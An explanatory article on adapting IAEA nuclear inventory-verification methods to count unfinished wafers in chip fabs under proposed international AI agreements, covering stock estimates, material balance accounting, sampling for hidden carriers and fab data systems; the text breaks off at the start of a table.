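# Counting the wafers in process inside a running chip fab: physical inventory verification for AI agreements

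## Why inspectors would count unfinished wafers

Factories called fabs make computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, so the fab always holds a large stock of unfinished wafers, called work in progress (WIP). Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would cap or track the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems, and some would send inspectors into the fabs. Inspectors could count the WIP as it stood at a stated moment and compare the total with the fab's production records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already checks stocks of nuclear material in a similar way, but nobody appears to have written down the procedure for chips.

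### The route of a wafer through a fab

A modern fab starts with blank wafers 300 millimeters across, about the size of a dinner plate. Up to 25 of them go into a sealed plastic box called a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), which keeps dust off them between machines. The wafers in a box usually form one lot, a group that moves through the fab under a single identifier.

The fab then builds the chips layer by layer. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the coating, and an etcher cuts the pattern into the film below. Other machines implant ions, clean and polish the surface, or measure the result. The lot then returns for the next layer, often to the same machines. Two lots waiting side by side at one etcher may therefore have started two months apart, and an inspector cannot tell from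 a carrier's position how close its wafers are to completion.

Between steps, vehicles on ceiling rails carry the FOUPs from one process tool to the next. A vehicle lowers the FOUP onto a loading port, where a robot draws the wafers into the machine. Lots spend much of their time waiting, on shelves near the tools or in stockers, the automated storage units that hold FOUPs until a machine is free. SMT2020, a standard simulated fab used in *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Andelfinger, Bi and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of the scale. It has 1,314 machines and ten products, each with a route of 242 to 583 steps.

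A finished wafer leaves the fab for testing. Another plant cuts it into separate chips, or dies, and packages them. AI chips get their high-bandwidth memory during packaging. Some wafers never get this far because they break or fail a measurement and the operator scraps them.

### The reference fab

The numbers in the following sections all come from one imaginary factory, the reference fab. It starts 50,000 wafers a month and each wafer stays 90 days. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the stock inside any steady system as the rate of arrival multiplied by the time each item stays:

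50,000 wafers a month × 3 months = 150,000 wafers in process

At 25 wafers to a carrier, that is 6,000 full carriers.

Each lot in the reference fab goes through 1,000 process steps. The fab starts 2,000 full lots a month, so it must complete two million lot-steps a month, or about 46 a minute, day and night. On average, a lot begins a new step about every two hours.

These figures are plausible for a large fab making leading-edge chips. Twelve weeks is a common industry figure for the time a wafer spends in a fab, and the most advanced processes take longer, so 90 days is if anything too short. Thirty more days would add 50,000 wafers to the stock. The longest route in SMT2020 has far fewer than 1,000 steps, but leading-edge logic chips have more layers than the products in most simulation models, and their routes usually have on the order of 1,000 steps. Even with 583 steps, the fab would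 complete about 27 lot-steps a minute. A newer building may start fewer than half of the assumed 50,000 wafers a month, while the largest sites, with several connected buildings, start many more.

The assumption that carriers are full is the weakest of the set. Carriers are often only partly full because engineers split lots to try out changes, customers order small quantities, and broken wafers leave empty slots. The figure of 6,000 is therefore a minimum. The table shows how the stock and the number of boxes change with the assumptions.

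| Fab | Starts a month | Days in process | Wafers in process | Carriers with 25 wafers | Carriers with 15 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab | 50,000 | 90 | 150,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Slower process | 50,000 | 120 | 200,000 | 8,000 | 13,300 |
| Smaller fab | 20,000 | 90 | 60,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Very large site | 100,000 | 90 | 300,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

Empty carriers and the test wafers that engineers use to check their machines would come on top of these figures.

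### From wafers to AI chips

An AI agreement cares about chips, so a count of wafers needs a rate of exchange. The main die of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures about 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area that a scanner can expose at once. A standard approximation for the number of dies of area *S* on a round wafer of diameter *d* is

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where the second term allows for the incomplete dies at the edge. With *d* = 300 and *S* = 814 the result is about 63. Defects spoil some of these, although manufacturers rescue many flawed dies by switching off the faulty part. If roughly two in three end up usable, a wafer yields about 40 large AI chips and 1,000 wafers yield about 40,000. Some newer products join two such dies in one package, which halves the number of packages.

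At this rate, a full carrier holds enough wafers to make 1,000 AI chips, which is a large number by the standards of the proposed agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require states to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. One wafer yields more than twice that many chips. According to the draft, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the chips from 1,000 wafers would be worth about $1.25 billion.

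Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a higher threshold. For a rough estimate of inspection costs, he assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. In the reference fab, that many chips would come from 250 to 2,500 wafers, enough to fill 10 to 100 of the 6,000 carriers. Inspectors would be looking for about 0.17 to 1.7 percent of the stock.

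### Why the records need an outside check

A fab's production database logs every lot at every step. Inspectors would still count boxes of wafers, though reading the log would seem simpler, because the operator writes the log. An operator who wanted to make more AI chips than an agreement allowed could start lots that never appear in the records shown to inspectors, report good wafers as scrap, or enter AI wafers under the name of a permitted product. A careful operator could make the false records agree with one another.

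The operator's records would also have to match the wafers on the factory floor. Inspectors can calculate the book inventory, or how many wafers should be present, by adding recorded starts to the last verified count and subtracting recorded shipments and scrap. Suppose the operator of the reference fab hides 1,000 starts a month. Those wafers take 90 days to process, like any others, so on any given day the building would contain about 3,000 unrecorded wafers, enough to fill 120 carriers. The long production time helps inspectors because a single day's count covers three months of starts.

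The time wafers spend in the fab also determines how often inspectors need to count them. Inspectors would miss any wafer that enters and leaves between two counts. If every wafer took 90 days, inspectors counting every two months would see each one at least once. But fabs rush some priority lots through much faster, so the interval between counts would have to be shorter than the time the fastest lot spends in the fab.

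A count would be less effective against other kinds of cheating. If the operator records a wafer as scrap but keeps processing it, the floor holds one more wafer than the books show, and a count can find the surplus until the wafer ships. If the operator instead waits until the wafer is finished, then reports it as scrap and ships it the same day, the books match the floor, and only a check on scrap or shipments would catch the cheating. Recording a wafer under a false product name does not change the total. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. However, the memory is added only at packaging, and the circuits do not exist yet early in the process.

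Outright theft of unfinished wafers is a smaller worry, because a half-made wafer is of little use to anyone without a second fab that runs the same process.

### What published proposals ask of fab inspections

Most papers on verifying AI agreements describe chip production as a promising place to look because so few companies can do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. The literature says much less about what inspectors should do inside them. Of the eight detailed proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

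One of those three comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want inspections to establish both the quantity and the nature of a fab's chips. For the quantity, they suggest that inspectors use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. For the nature, inspectors could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for whatever control mechanisms the agreement requires. This sampling comes close to opening carriers of unfinished wafers, but its purpose is to check the design. The upper bound is easy to obtain and hard to fake, but loose. If inspectors could estimate the capacity of the reference fab only to within ten percent, 5,000 wafers a month, enough for 200,000 AI chips, could go unnoticed.

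Baker addresses under-reported production in an appendix that he calls a demonstration of feasibility, not a policy suggestion. He lists three countermeasures: instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply to register production levels, monitoring of the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of its perimeter and gates for undeclared shipments. His inspectors enter the fab to search for undeclared machines, not to count wafers. A wafer count would make each countermeasure easier to trust. A wafer returns to the lithography scanners dozens of times, and the number of visits differs from product to product, so inspectors would need to know the recipes to convert an instrument's record of exposures into a number of wafers. Gate monitoring records what enters and leaves the fab, and a count would show how many wafers are still inside.

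Checks at the gates are also weaker for wafers than for missiles, because one person can carry a full FOUP. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile.

Scher and Thiergart come closest to asking for a count. Their entry on fab inspections proposes using human inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to confirm that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims, applies the agreed on-chip measures and does no unauthorized production or distribution. A note adds that this "includes inventory audits." They do not say whether the inventory means wafers in process, finished chips or raw materials, or how an audit would work.

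The third proposal with fab inspections comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The report discusses human inspectors mainly in data centers. It treats secrecy there as a fairly small concern, because visitors who rely on their own senses would notice little beyond the layout and the hardware they came to check. Secrecy is probably a bigger concern in a fab, where the choice and arrangement of machines can itself be a trade secret. The report's other concern, scale, applies to both places. The world already has millions of AI chips, too many to inspect in full at short intervals, so the report reserves inspectors for initial checks, small re-inspections and random samples.

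More recent work has not filled the gap. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a maximum number of chips among the things fab inspections could verify, which presupposes some way of counting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring fabrication to make sure that new chips are not the product of forbidden research. That is a question about performance, which a laboratory can answer by taking a few chips apart. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, focus on hardware integrity and argue for several layers of protection because no single technique is enough.

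*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is the most optimistic of the group. It rates physical inspection of both fabs and data centers as "currently deployable," though it acknowledges that inspection is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The rating seems generous for fabs, because the technology-readiness assessment it cites covers periodic inspections of data centers, where the chips stay in their racks.

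The draft superintelligence agreement depends heavily on this missing procedure. Article VI starts monitoring at fabrication and allows the treaty's governing council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. If tracking and monitoring are not feasible at a plant, or the plant has not put them in place, it must stop producing AI chips until the treaty's technical body is satisfied. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

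## How nuclear inspectors verify a physical inventory

The IAEA's procedure for checking a stock of nuclear material has two parts. The plant operator first counts everything in the plant, which is called physical inventory taking (PIT). Inspectors then test the operator's figures in a physical inventory verification (PIV). Under the definition in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors start from the operator's list of items, and they usually examine only a random sample of it.

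The arithmetic relies on the conservation of matter. As the IAEA (1985) explained in *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the stock inside an area can change only through what enters, what leaves, and what the plant produces or destroys. The IAEA therefore divides plants into material balance areas, each with a boundary where the operator can measure everything that crosses. A power reactor is usually one area. A medium-sized fuel factory might have three: the store for incoming material, the process lines, and the area for finished fuel. A fab could be a single area, with blank wafers entering and finished or scrapped wafers leaving.

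### The operator's count

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) gives the fullest account of the operator's part. Each plant writes a general plan for its counts, then an instruction for each count that names the people, places and times. Staff move the material to positions where they can measure it, and pack it so that an inspector can reach every item. They sort the items into strata, which are groups with similar physical and chemical properties, such as all the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The team puts a colored label on each item as it is counted so that nobody lists it twice. The people who prepare the list should not be the ones who check it.

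The operator also has to set a time for material to stop moving and include every recorded change up to the date of the count. Otherwise, a drum that leaves on the day of the count could appear both on the list and among the shipments.

The count produces an itemized list of the material present, organized by location and type. The operator gives the inspectors this list and the ledger, and they can begin their verification the day after the count ends.

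A fab could produce such a list much faster than a nuclear plant, because its production database already records each carrier's location and wafer count. But a printout of the database only repeats the book inventory. If the operator has kept 80 carriers out of the database, they will be missing from the printout too. The list is a real count only if a person or a sensor detects each carrier where it stands.

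### The inspectors' check

Inspectors first update the book inventory from their previous visit, checking the arithmetic and tracing entries to supporting documents such as shipping papers and weighing records. They also compare the accounts with the operating records. At a reactor, the recorded running time and power output should be consistent with the amount of plutonium the operator reports. Inspectors at a fab could similarly compare recorded wafer starts with deliveries of blank wafers.

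Inspectors then count the items, read their identity numbers and draw a random sample from each stratum for closer examination. Sampling by stratum lets them use one measurement method for each group of similar items. The sample size depends on the number of items in the stratum, the number an operator would have to falsify to divert a worthwhile amount, and how much risk the IAEA will accept of missing every falsified item.

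Some tests give only a yes or a no, as when an inspector holds a detector to a fuel assembly to check whether it emits the expected radiation or is a dummy. For powders and liquids, inspectors must also measure the quantity, because a genuine drum can hold less uranium than declared. They weigh the containers and send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect: a gross defect, where all or most of an item's declared material is missing; a partial defect, where some fraction remains; and a bias defect, where only a little is missing.

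How much material matters is partly a political decision. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. An AI agreement would need an equivalent number of wafers, which can't be derived from physics. Baker's range, equivalent to 250 to 2,500 wafers, is a possible starting point.

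### Seals, cameras and borrowed material

A count that takes several days gives an operator time to show inspectors the same item twice. Inspectors guard against this with seals and cameras. A seal, often made with a loop of wire or optical fiber, closes a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Simple seals carry a unique number and unique markings, while electronic ones log every opening and closing. Inspectors seal items they have checked, and they can also seal unchecked items to keep them unchanged until someone has time to measure them. At fuel factories, they set up temporary cameras for the hours when verification pauses.

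When inspectors find a broken seal, they no longer know what happened to the contents and have to measure them again, though the break does not prove that anyone took anything.

Seals are less useful in a running fab because the average lot must go into another machine about every two hours, and its wafers cannot leave a sealed carrier. Inspectors could seal lots that engineers have put on hold, or seal a carrier for the few minutes between finding it and opening it. For everything else, they would depend on cameras and the carriers' identity tags.

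The IAEA also looks for borrowing, where an operator who has removed fuel from one plant brings in similar fuel from another for the count, so that inspectors count the same fuel at both. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects the two plants at the same time or within a short period. A fab operator with unrecorded wafers would instead want to move them out of the building before the count. The best hiding place is probably another fab, which has clean storage and staff used to handling carriers. Simultaneous inspections would help here too, as would watching the exits from the moment the operator learns that inspectors are coming.

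### The material balance

The result of the whole exercise is one number, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

The expression in brackets is the book inventory, and the last term is the counted inventory. The table explains each term and applies it to the reference fab over two months. In the example, the operator has started 1,000 wafers a month off the books since the last count, and none has left yet.

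| Term | Meaning | Reference fab (wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| PB | Physical inventory at the beginning, from the last count | 150,000 |
| X | Recorded increases, such as receipts or wafer starts | 100,000 |
| Y | Recorded decreases, such as shipments and scrap | 100,000 |
| PE | Physical inventory at the end, from the new count | 152,000 |
| MUF | Book inventory minus physical inventory | −2,000 |

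A positive MUF means material is missing, and a negative MUF means there is more than the books show. The inspectors get a MUF of −2,000 only if the new count includes the extra wafers. If the operator leaves the 80 carriers holding those wafers off the itemized list and nobody notices, PE is 150,000 and MUF is zero.

The meaning of MUF depends on the kind of plant. The IAEA separates item facilities from bulk handling facilities. Most reactors are item facilities, because their fuel arrives, stays and leaves in sealed units that inspectors can count. MUF there should be zero, and any other result points to a problem that someone has to investigate, even if it turns out to be only a clerical mistake. Fuel factories and enrichment plants are bulk handling facilities, which handle powder, liquid or gas. Their MUF is almost never zero, because every weighing has some error and some material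 sticks to the equipment, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

A dishonest operator can exploit that error by removing a little material without falsifying the records and hoping that the loss will be taken for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. When a plant closes its balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. An error of 0.3 percent in a stock of 150,000 wafers would be 450 wafers, enough for about 18,000 AI chips.

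A fab need not accept any such margin, because wafers are discrete items and the expected discrepancy is zero. A wafer changes at every step but still counts as one wafer, just as inspectors count a fuel assembly as one assembly even as its uranium burns up and plutonium forms. Splitting a lot regroups the wafers without changing their number. Nuclear accountants record this kind of change as rebatching, which enters a decrease in one batch and a matching increase in another on the same date.

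The first complication is that inspectors trust the serial number on a fuel assembly only if the assembly is hard to take apart. Where an operator could easily exchange the rods inside, the 1985 guide calls for more detailed accounting. A wafer carrier is very easy to open, so its tag identifies the carrier but gives no assurance about the wafers inside. The second complication is clerical error. A power reactor moves a few dozen or a few hundred large fuel assemblies at each refueling, but the reference fab completes 46 lot-steps a minute. Among 150,000 wafers, there will be at least one that broke recently and that nobody has yet recorded as scrap. An expected value of zero therefore means that the operator has to explain each discrepancy, and an agreement would have to allow time for that.

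### Material still in process

Much of the stock in a nuclear plant may be inside machines on the day of the count. The IAEA's handbook lets operators plan for a complete clean-out, a partial one, or none at all, with no down time. It calls the last option an in-process PIT. In practice, the choice depends on how much material is in the machines and how hard it is to reach.

A plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium turns uranium hexafluoride into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and loads the pellets into rods. It may hold several hundred tonnes of uranium in many forms. According to the IAEA guide, the operator normally halts production for a few days for a physical inventory, collects the material at agreed points, cleans out all the process lines and measures the scrap removed from them. Even then, some material, called hold-up, stays in filters and pipes.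 Operators estimate it with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and they recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

The clean-out is meant to put loose material into containers that inspectors can count. A fab would need to do less, because its material already consists of items. Its machines would only have to finish the wafers they hold and return them to their carriers. But a fuel factory already shuts down one to four times a year for counts or other reasons, while a fab normally has no such break, so the cost of stopping would be a much stronger objection for a fab.

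An enrichment plant keeps running while inspectors verify its inventory. It feeds uranium hexafluoride gas through a cascade, a series of connected centrifuges that concentrate the useful isotope. For the count, the operator connects the feed to measured containers and directs the outgoing gas into emptied vessels, so everything outside the cascade is in containers that staff can list and inspectors can weigh. The operator doesn't empty the cascade itself, which is acceptable because it holds only a small part of the plant's uranium. A fab could leave wafers in its machines during a count for the same reason only if the machines held a small part of its wafers.

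In the 1980s, mixed-oxide plants, which make fuel containing plutonium, cleaned out their lines for a full count two to four times a year. Because plutonium can be used directly in a weapon, the IAEA wanted to detect a diversion within about four weeks, so inspectors also came once or twice a month while the plants were running. They examined the process stages one after another, each during a pause if possible, and kept their own records of what passed between stages. An operator who moved material ahead of the inspectors would also have had to falsify those transfers.

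Inspectors can count nuclear fuel stage by stage because the material moves mainly in one direction, from powder to pellets to rods. Wafers, however, keep returning to the same kinds of machine. If inspectors counted the wafers at the etchers and then moved on to the lithography scanners, they would soon find wafers there that they had already counted, while uncounted wafers moved to the etchers. A fab count would have to follow individual carriers instead of areas.

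Reactors that refuel without shutting down, such as the Canadian CANDU design, are the hardest to inventory. Remote-controlled machines push small fuel bundles into the core and take others out, and no inspector can look inside. After an initial inventory, the IAEA assumes that as many bundles come out as go in, unless the operating data or surveillance equipment shows an anomaly. Cameras, seals and automatic bundle counters along the fuel's route support this assumption. Inspectors might be able to make a similar assumption about wafers inside process tools, since a tool has few openings and holds a wafer for hours at most.

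Most other power reactors shut down every 12 to 18 months for refueling, and inspectors check the core before the operator closes it. If a calendar year passes without a shutdown, inspectors carry out what the IAEA calls a PIV equivalent. They verify all the other fuel at the plant but leave the core closed, because it has been under seal since the previous verification. The inventory list for the core comes from the operator's record of the last loading, and inspectors examine the fuel itself when the operator next opens the core. This is a precedent for postponing part of a check at a fab, provided that a seal or a camera covers that part until inspectors can check it.

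Some processes are also secret, so a state can ask for a special material balance area around a step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure only what goes in and out. For enrichment plants, the 1985 guide described the equipment needed to watch the whole perimeter of a closed cascade hall as complex, costly and intrusive. The alternative was to let inspectors into the hall at short notice, a limited number of times a year, for agreed activities such as comparing the pipework with drawings and applying seals. The IAEA still uses these visits, now called limited frequency unannounced access. Chip companies with sensitive production areas would face much the same choice between perimeter monitoring and short-notice visits.

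### How much work it takes

The 1985 guide contains the most detailed published figures on inspection effort, and they describe the plants and instruments of that time. The guide measures effort in man-days, each of which is up to eight hours of access to a plant by one inspector. A short visit to change the film in a camera also counts as a man-day, so the IAEA warned that comparisons between plants could be misleading.

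| Facility in the 1980s | Material in process during the count | Man-days for the yearly PIV | Man-days for all routine inspections in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water reactor | Core checked while open for refueling | 5–8 | 14–16 |
| Large reactor refueled while running | Core inferred from input and output | 4 | 40–50 |
| Large critical assembly | Fuel in the core and in storage checked | 20–40 | 170–280 |
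| Low-enriched fuel plant | Lines stopped and cleaned out | 30 | 70–80 |
| Enrichment plant | Gas left in the cascade | 50 | about 116 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | Full counts after clean-out, stage-by-stage checks between them | not given separately | up to 600 |
| Reprocessing plant | Plant cleaned out | 20 for two counts | about 850 |

The reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, takes 850 man-days of inspection because inspectors are present around the clock while it operates. They spend only 20 of those man-days on the counts. At plants that handle weapons-usable material, inspectors spend most of their time following the flow of material between counts.

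The best comparison for a fab is a critical assembly, a research device in which physicists arrange fuel to study chain reactions at almost no power. The fuel may consist of hundreds of thousands of small plates, pins or rods, which staff keep in drawers and constantly rearrange. A significant quantity could be a few hundred to several thousand items, which is close to Baker's range for wafers. If a count at the reference fab also took 20 to 40 man-days, a team of ten would need two to four days. But the average lot would begin more than 20 new steps in two days, so the team could not simply walk through the building with a list.

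In 2024 the IAEA performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. For 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported a similar number of activities and more than 14,000 calendar days of work by inspectors, or somewhat under five days per activity. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). Chip inspections would be a small addition to a system of this size, since counting wafers every two months at each of the fewer than 20 cutting-edge fabs would take fewer than 120 inspections a year.

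In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of high-enriched uranium, about the same as the four weeks in the 1985 guide. That goal depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon, whereas the detection time for a fab depends on its fastest lots.

The use of surprise has changed. The standard notice for a routine inspection is still a week, or 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, although the IAEA may make some visits without warning. For fuel factories, it has developed short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly sends data on the plant's operations to an electronic "mailbox," almost in real time. The operator does not know when inspectors will next arrive, so it must commit to its account before learning whether anyone will check it. The IAEA intends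 the method to cover all domestic transfers of nuclear material, as well as borrowing between plants.

Short-notice inspections would suit a fab better than an annual count announced in advance. The data already exist in electronic form, so a fab could deposit a list of its wafer carriers every hour. Short notice also matters more at a fab than at a nuclear facility because the carriers are portable, and with a week's warning an operator could put 80 of them in a truck.

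### Missing items and unlisted items

The IAEA's procedure is designed to find missing material. A state that wants a bomb would take material out of a plant, so the operator's list would contain items that are absent, empty or fake. All three of the IAEA's sizes of defect describe missing material. Inspectors therefore start from a line on the list, go to the place it gives and look for the item. If enough lines are false, a random sample will probably include one of them.

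An operator who makes too many AI chips has extra wafers, and the simplest way to hide them is to leave them off the list. Inspectors cannot find those wafers by sampling from the list. Suppose the reference fab has 6,000 listed carriers and 80 unlisted ones. Inspectors could check all 6,000 listed carriers, find every one as declared, and still miss the 80.

Inspectors therefore also have to choose carriers on the floor and look for them on the list. Financial auditors likewise test separately whether recorded assets exist and whether the records are complete. If inspectors could draw 100 carriers at random from all 6,080 in the building, they would have a 73 percent chance of picking at least one of the 80 unlisted carriers. With 200 carriers, the chance would be 93 percent.

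Sampling from the list is still useful, because an operator could also put extra wafers into listed carriers. A carrier declared to hold 15 wafers may hold 25, and one declared empty may be full. An inspector who opens either one will see the difference.

Missing wafers matter too, though less. If an operator ships finished wafers without recording them, the floor holds fewer wafers than the list shows, and a shortage of 1,000 would cancel a surplus of 1,000 in the total. Inspectors should therefore match the list to the floor carrier by carrier and not rely on MUF alone.

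Nuclear safeguards had a known weakness in detecting undeclared material. In 1985 the IAEA acknowledged that it had no specific procedure for checking whether a state's first inventory report was complete, and that its statute did not allow it to search for clandestine activity. It later gained wider powers, notably through the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, and it now wipes surfaces with cloth and analyzes the dust for traces of undeclared work. A hidden wafer leaves no comparable trace because it goes through the same machines and chemicals as the declared wafers.

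Even in the 1980s, inspectors had some ways to detect unreported material inside a declared plant. One concern was that an operator might put extra uranium into a research reactor to make plutonium. This would take many hundreds of transfers in and out of the core each year, compared with a few dozen in normal operation, so a camera recording the transfers would reveal it. Extra wafers in a fab also create extra activity, but proportionally far less. The 80 unlisted carriers would add about 37 lot-steps an hour to a normal rate of nearly 2,800, an increase of 1.3 percent, which ordinary variation in production could easily hide.

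A physical search is more promising, because the inspectors have to search only one building instead of a whole country. But it assumes that they can draw carriers at random. An operator would hide carriers in a maintenance room or on a shelf missing from the floor plan, rather than spread them evenly around the fab. The IAEA addresses a similar problem through design information verification. Inspectors compare a plant with its declared design when it is new and again at intervals, and they keep the right to do so until it is decommissioned. Fab inspectors would need the same right, because fair sampling requires a complete list of the places where a carrier could be.

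## Listing and locating every carrier

The operator of the reference fab would have to list about 6,000 full carriers and give the location of each. No single database holds all the information needed for this list. The manufacturing execution system (MES), the fab's main production database, records which wafers make up each lot, what product they are and which step comes next. A second program, the material control system (MCS), sends commands to the stockers and ceiling vehicles and tracks the material inside them, according to *MCS(Material Control Systems)*, a product description from Muratec, a Japanese maker of this equipment. The process tools also keep their own logs.

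### The record behind each entry

| Entry on the list | System that supplies it | Physical event behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier identifier | MCS and tool log | A reader at a stocker port or load port reads the carrier's tag |
| Lot and wafer identifiers | MES | Staff or a sorting machine register the wafers at the start, and again when a lot splits |
| Slot map (which of the 25 slots hold a wafer) | Tool log, sometimes copied to the MES | A sensor scans the open carrier at a load port |
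| Product code | MES | None |
| Process step | MES | A tool signals that it has finished the previous step |
| Location | MCS, and the MES for load ports | A vehicle or crane picks the carrier up or sets it down |
| Time of last movement | MCS | The same pickup or set-down |

The product code is the weakest entry. A planner assigns it when the lot starts, and no routine sensor reading confirms it.

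The fullest records come from the load port, where a process tool receives carriers. Critical Manufacturing's *Runtime Behavior*, the documentation for a commercial MES, describes the sequence. A sensor detects that a carrier has arrived, and a reader takes the identifier from its tag. The MES registers the carrier at that port and checks that it contains a lot due for a step there. The MES starts the lot only after the tool has read the slot map. If a check fails, the MES puts the carrier on hold. The tool reports when processing begins and ends. Where the fab tracks wafers individually, the tool also reports when each wafer starts and finishes, so a full lot can generate more than 50 time-stamped events at a single step.

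Kontron AIS, another software supplier, gives the same conditions for processing in its summary, *SEMI E87*: the carrier is in place, and the system has read and validated the carrier's identifier and slot map. Robinson explains in *Cycle Time Improvement for 300mm Fabs* that tools in highly automated fabs report the end of a run themselves, while a less automated fab may record nothing until an operator arrives.

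Each movement between tools begins with a request from the MES. *Method, system, and storage medium for resolving transport errors* (2004), a patent application, describes the steps. The MES reserves a load port and passes a transfer job to the MCS, which sends a vehicle to collect the carrier. At the destination, the vehicle and the tool exchange infrared signals to confirm that the port is ready, and the vehicle sets the carrier down. If the delivery keeps failing, the vehicle takes the carrier to a stocker and the MCS reports the failure.

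SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, publishes standards for most of these messages, so inspectors could ask for much the same data at any modern fab. Under SEMI's E88 standard, a stocker reports to the host computer on its controller, its crane, each transfer command and each carrier. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E88* adds that the data also cover individual ports and shelves. E82 does the same for transport systems, including overhead vehicles. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E82 Standard* explains that the host receives a notice of each carrier handoff, change in vehicle status and fault. E87 specifies how the host and a tool associate a carrier with a load port and verify the carrier's identifier and slot map. E99 specifies how a tag reader communicates with the computer that controls it, and E90 covers wafer tracking inside a tool.

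E82 and E88 both describe only the equipment behavior visible to the host, and leave internal operation to the manufacturer. A stocker could apparently comply while reporting a carrier's shelf from a stored record, days after the carrier's tag was last read. SEMI also wrote a standard for the whole material handling system, E153, but now lists it as inactive, so inspectors should expect separate data from the stockers and the vehicles.

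A record's value as evidence also depends on settings that the operator chooses. Critical Manufacturing's *Container E87 Carrier Read* describes two ways to check a slot map. In one, the tool sends its reading to the MES for comparison. In the other, the tool makes the comparison and the MES does not store the reading. In the second case, the slot map on the operator's list would be what the MES expected, and the only evidence for it would be the absence of an alarm.

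Carrier identifiers have a similar weakness. Where a port has no working tag reader, Critical Manufacturing's *Container E87 No Carrier Read* includes a setting that moves the carrier straight from "Id Not Read" to "Id Verification Ok." An inspector who saw only the final status would assume that a machine had read the tag. Good readings may also be lost, because in the normal sequence Critical Manufacturing's template deletes its stored data on a carrier, including the slot map, once the carrier has left the tool. Well before the first count, inspectors would need to see the settings and agree with the operator on how long to keep the raw messages.

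The list should have one line per carrier, with the lots it holds listed underneath. Factory software that can handle several lots in one carrier has become common, according to the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Factory Integration* (2023), an industry planning document, although lots that mix products are still fairly rare.

### Where carriers sit

Many carriers are in storage at any moment. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (Chalil Madathil, Nambiar and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional layout, in which stockers stand at the ends of the processing bays, along the central aisle, and have room for all the fab's work in progress. Many fabs also hang shelves, called overhead buffers, beside the ceiling track, and Muratec also offers buffers that stand in front of the tools (*Clean Factory Automation Systems*).

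Chipmakers rarely publish the capacity of their stockers or the size of their vehicle fleets, so the available figures come mostly from simulations. *Effects of Metrology Load Port Buffering in Automated 300mm Factories* (Wright, Shopbell and colleagues, 2002) modeled a fab that started 20,000 wafers a month. It had 330 tools and 24 bays, each with space for two stockers. Most tools had room for two lots at their load ports, lithography tools for four, wet benches for ten and furnaces for twelve. The tools could therefore hold more than 660 lots, while the fab had 430 to 465 in process in the standard configurations. But lots in that model took 16 or 17 days to finish. If they took 90 days, the same fab would hold about 2,400 full carriers, and most of them would have to wait away from the tools.

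The same reasoning gives a rough distribution of carriers in the reference fab. If the fab had as many machines as the SMT2020 model, 1,314, and two load ports on each, about 2,600 carriers could sit at tools. In *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated fleets of 100, 150 and 200 vehicles that received 60 to 120 transport tasks a minute. The reference fab would need 46 moves a minute if every carrier went directly to its next tool, and 92 if every carrier stopped in storage on the way, so a fleet of 100 to 200 vehicles seems about right. That fleet could hold at most 200 carriers at once, or 3 percent of the stock. Even with every load port and vehicle full, about 3,200 carriers would be in stockers and buffers.

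A fab also needs spare positions, because vehicles must always have somewhere to put a carrier down. The calculations below assume the reference fab has 10,000 positions in total.

| Place | Main record of a carrier there | Difficulty for inspectors |
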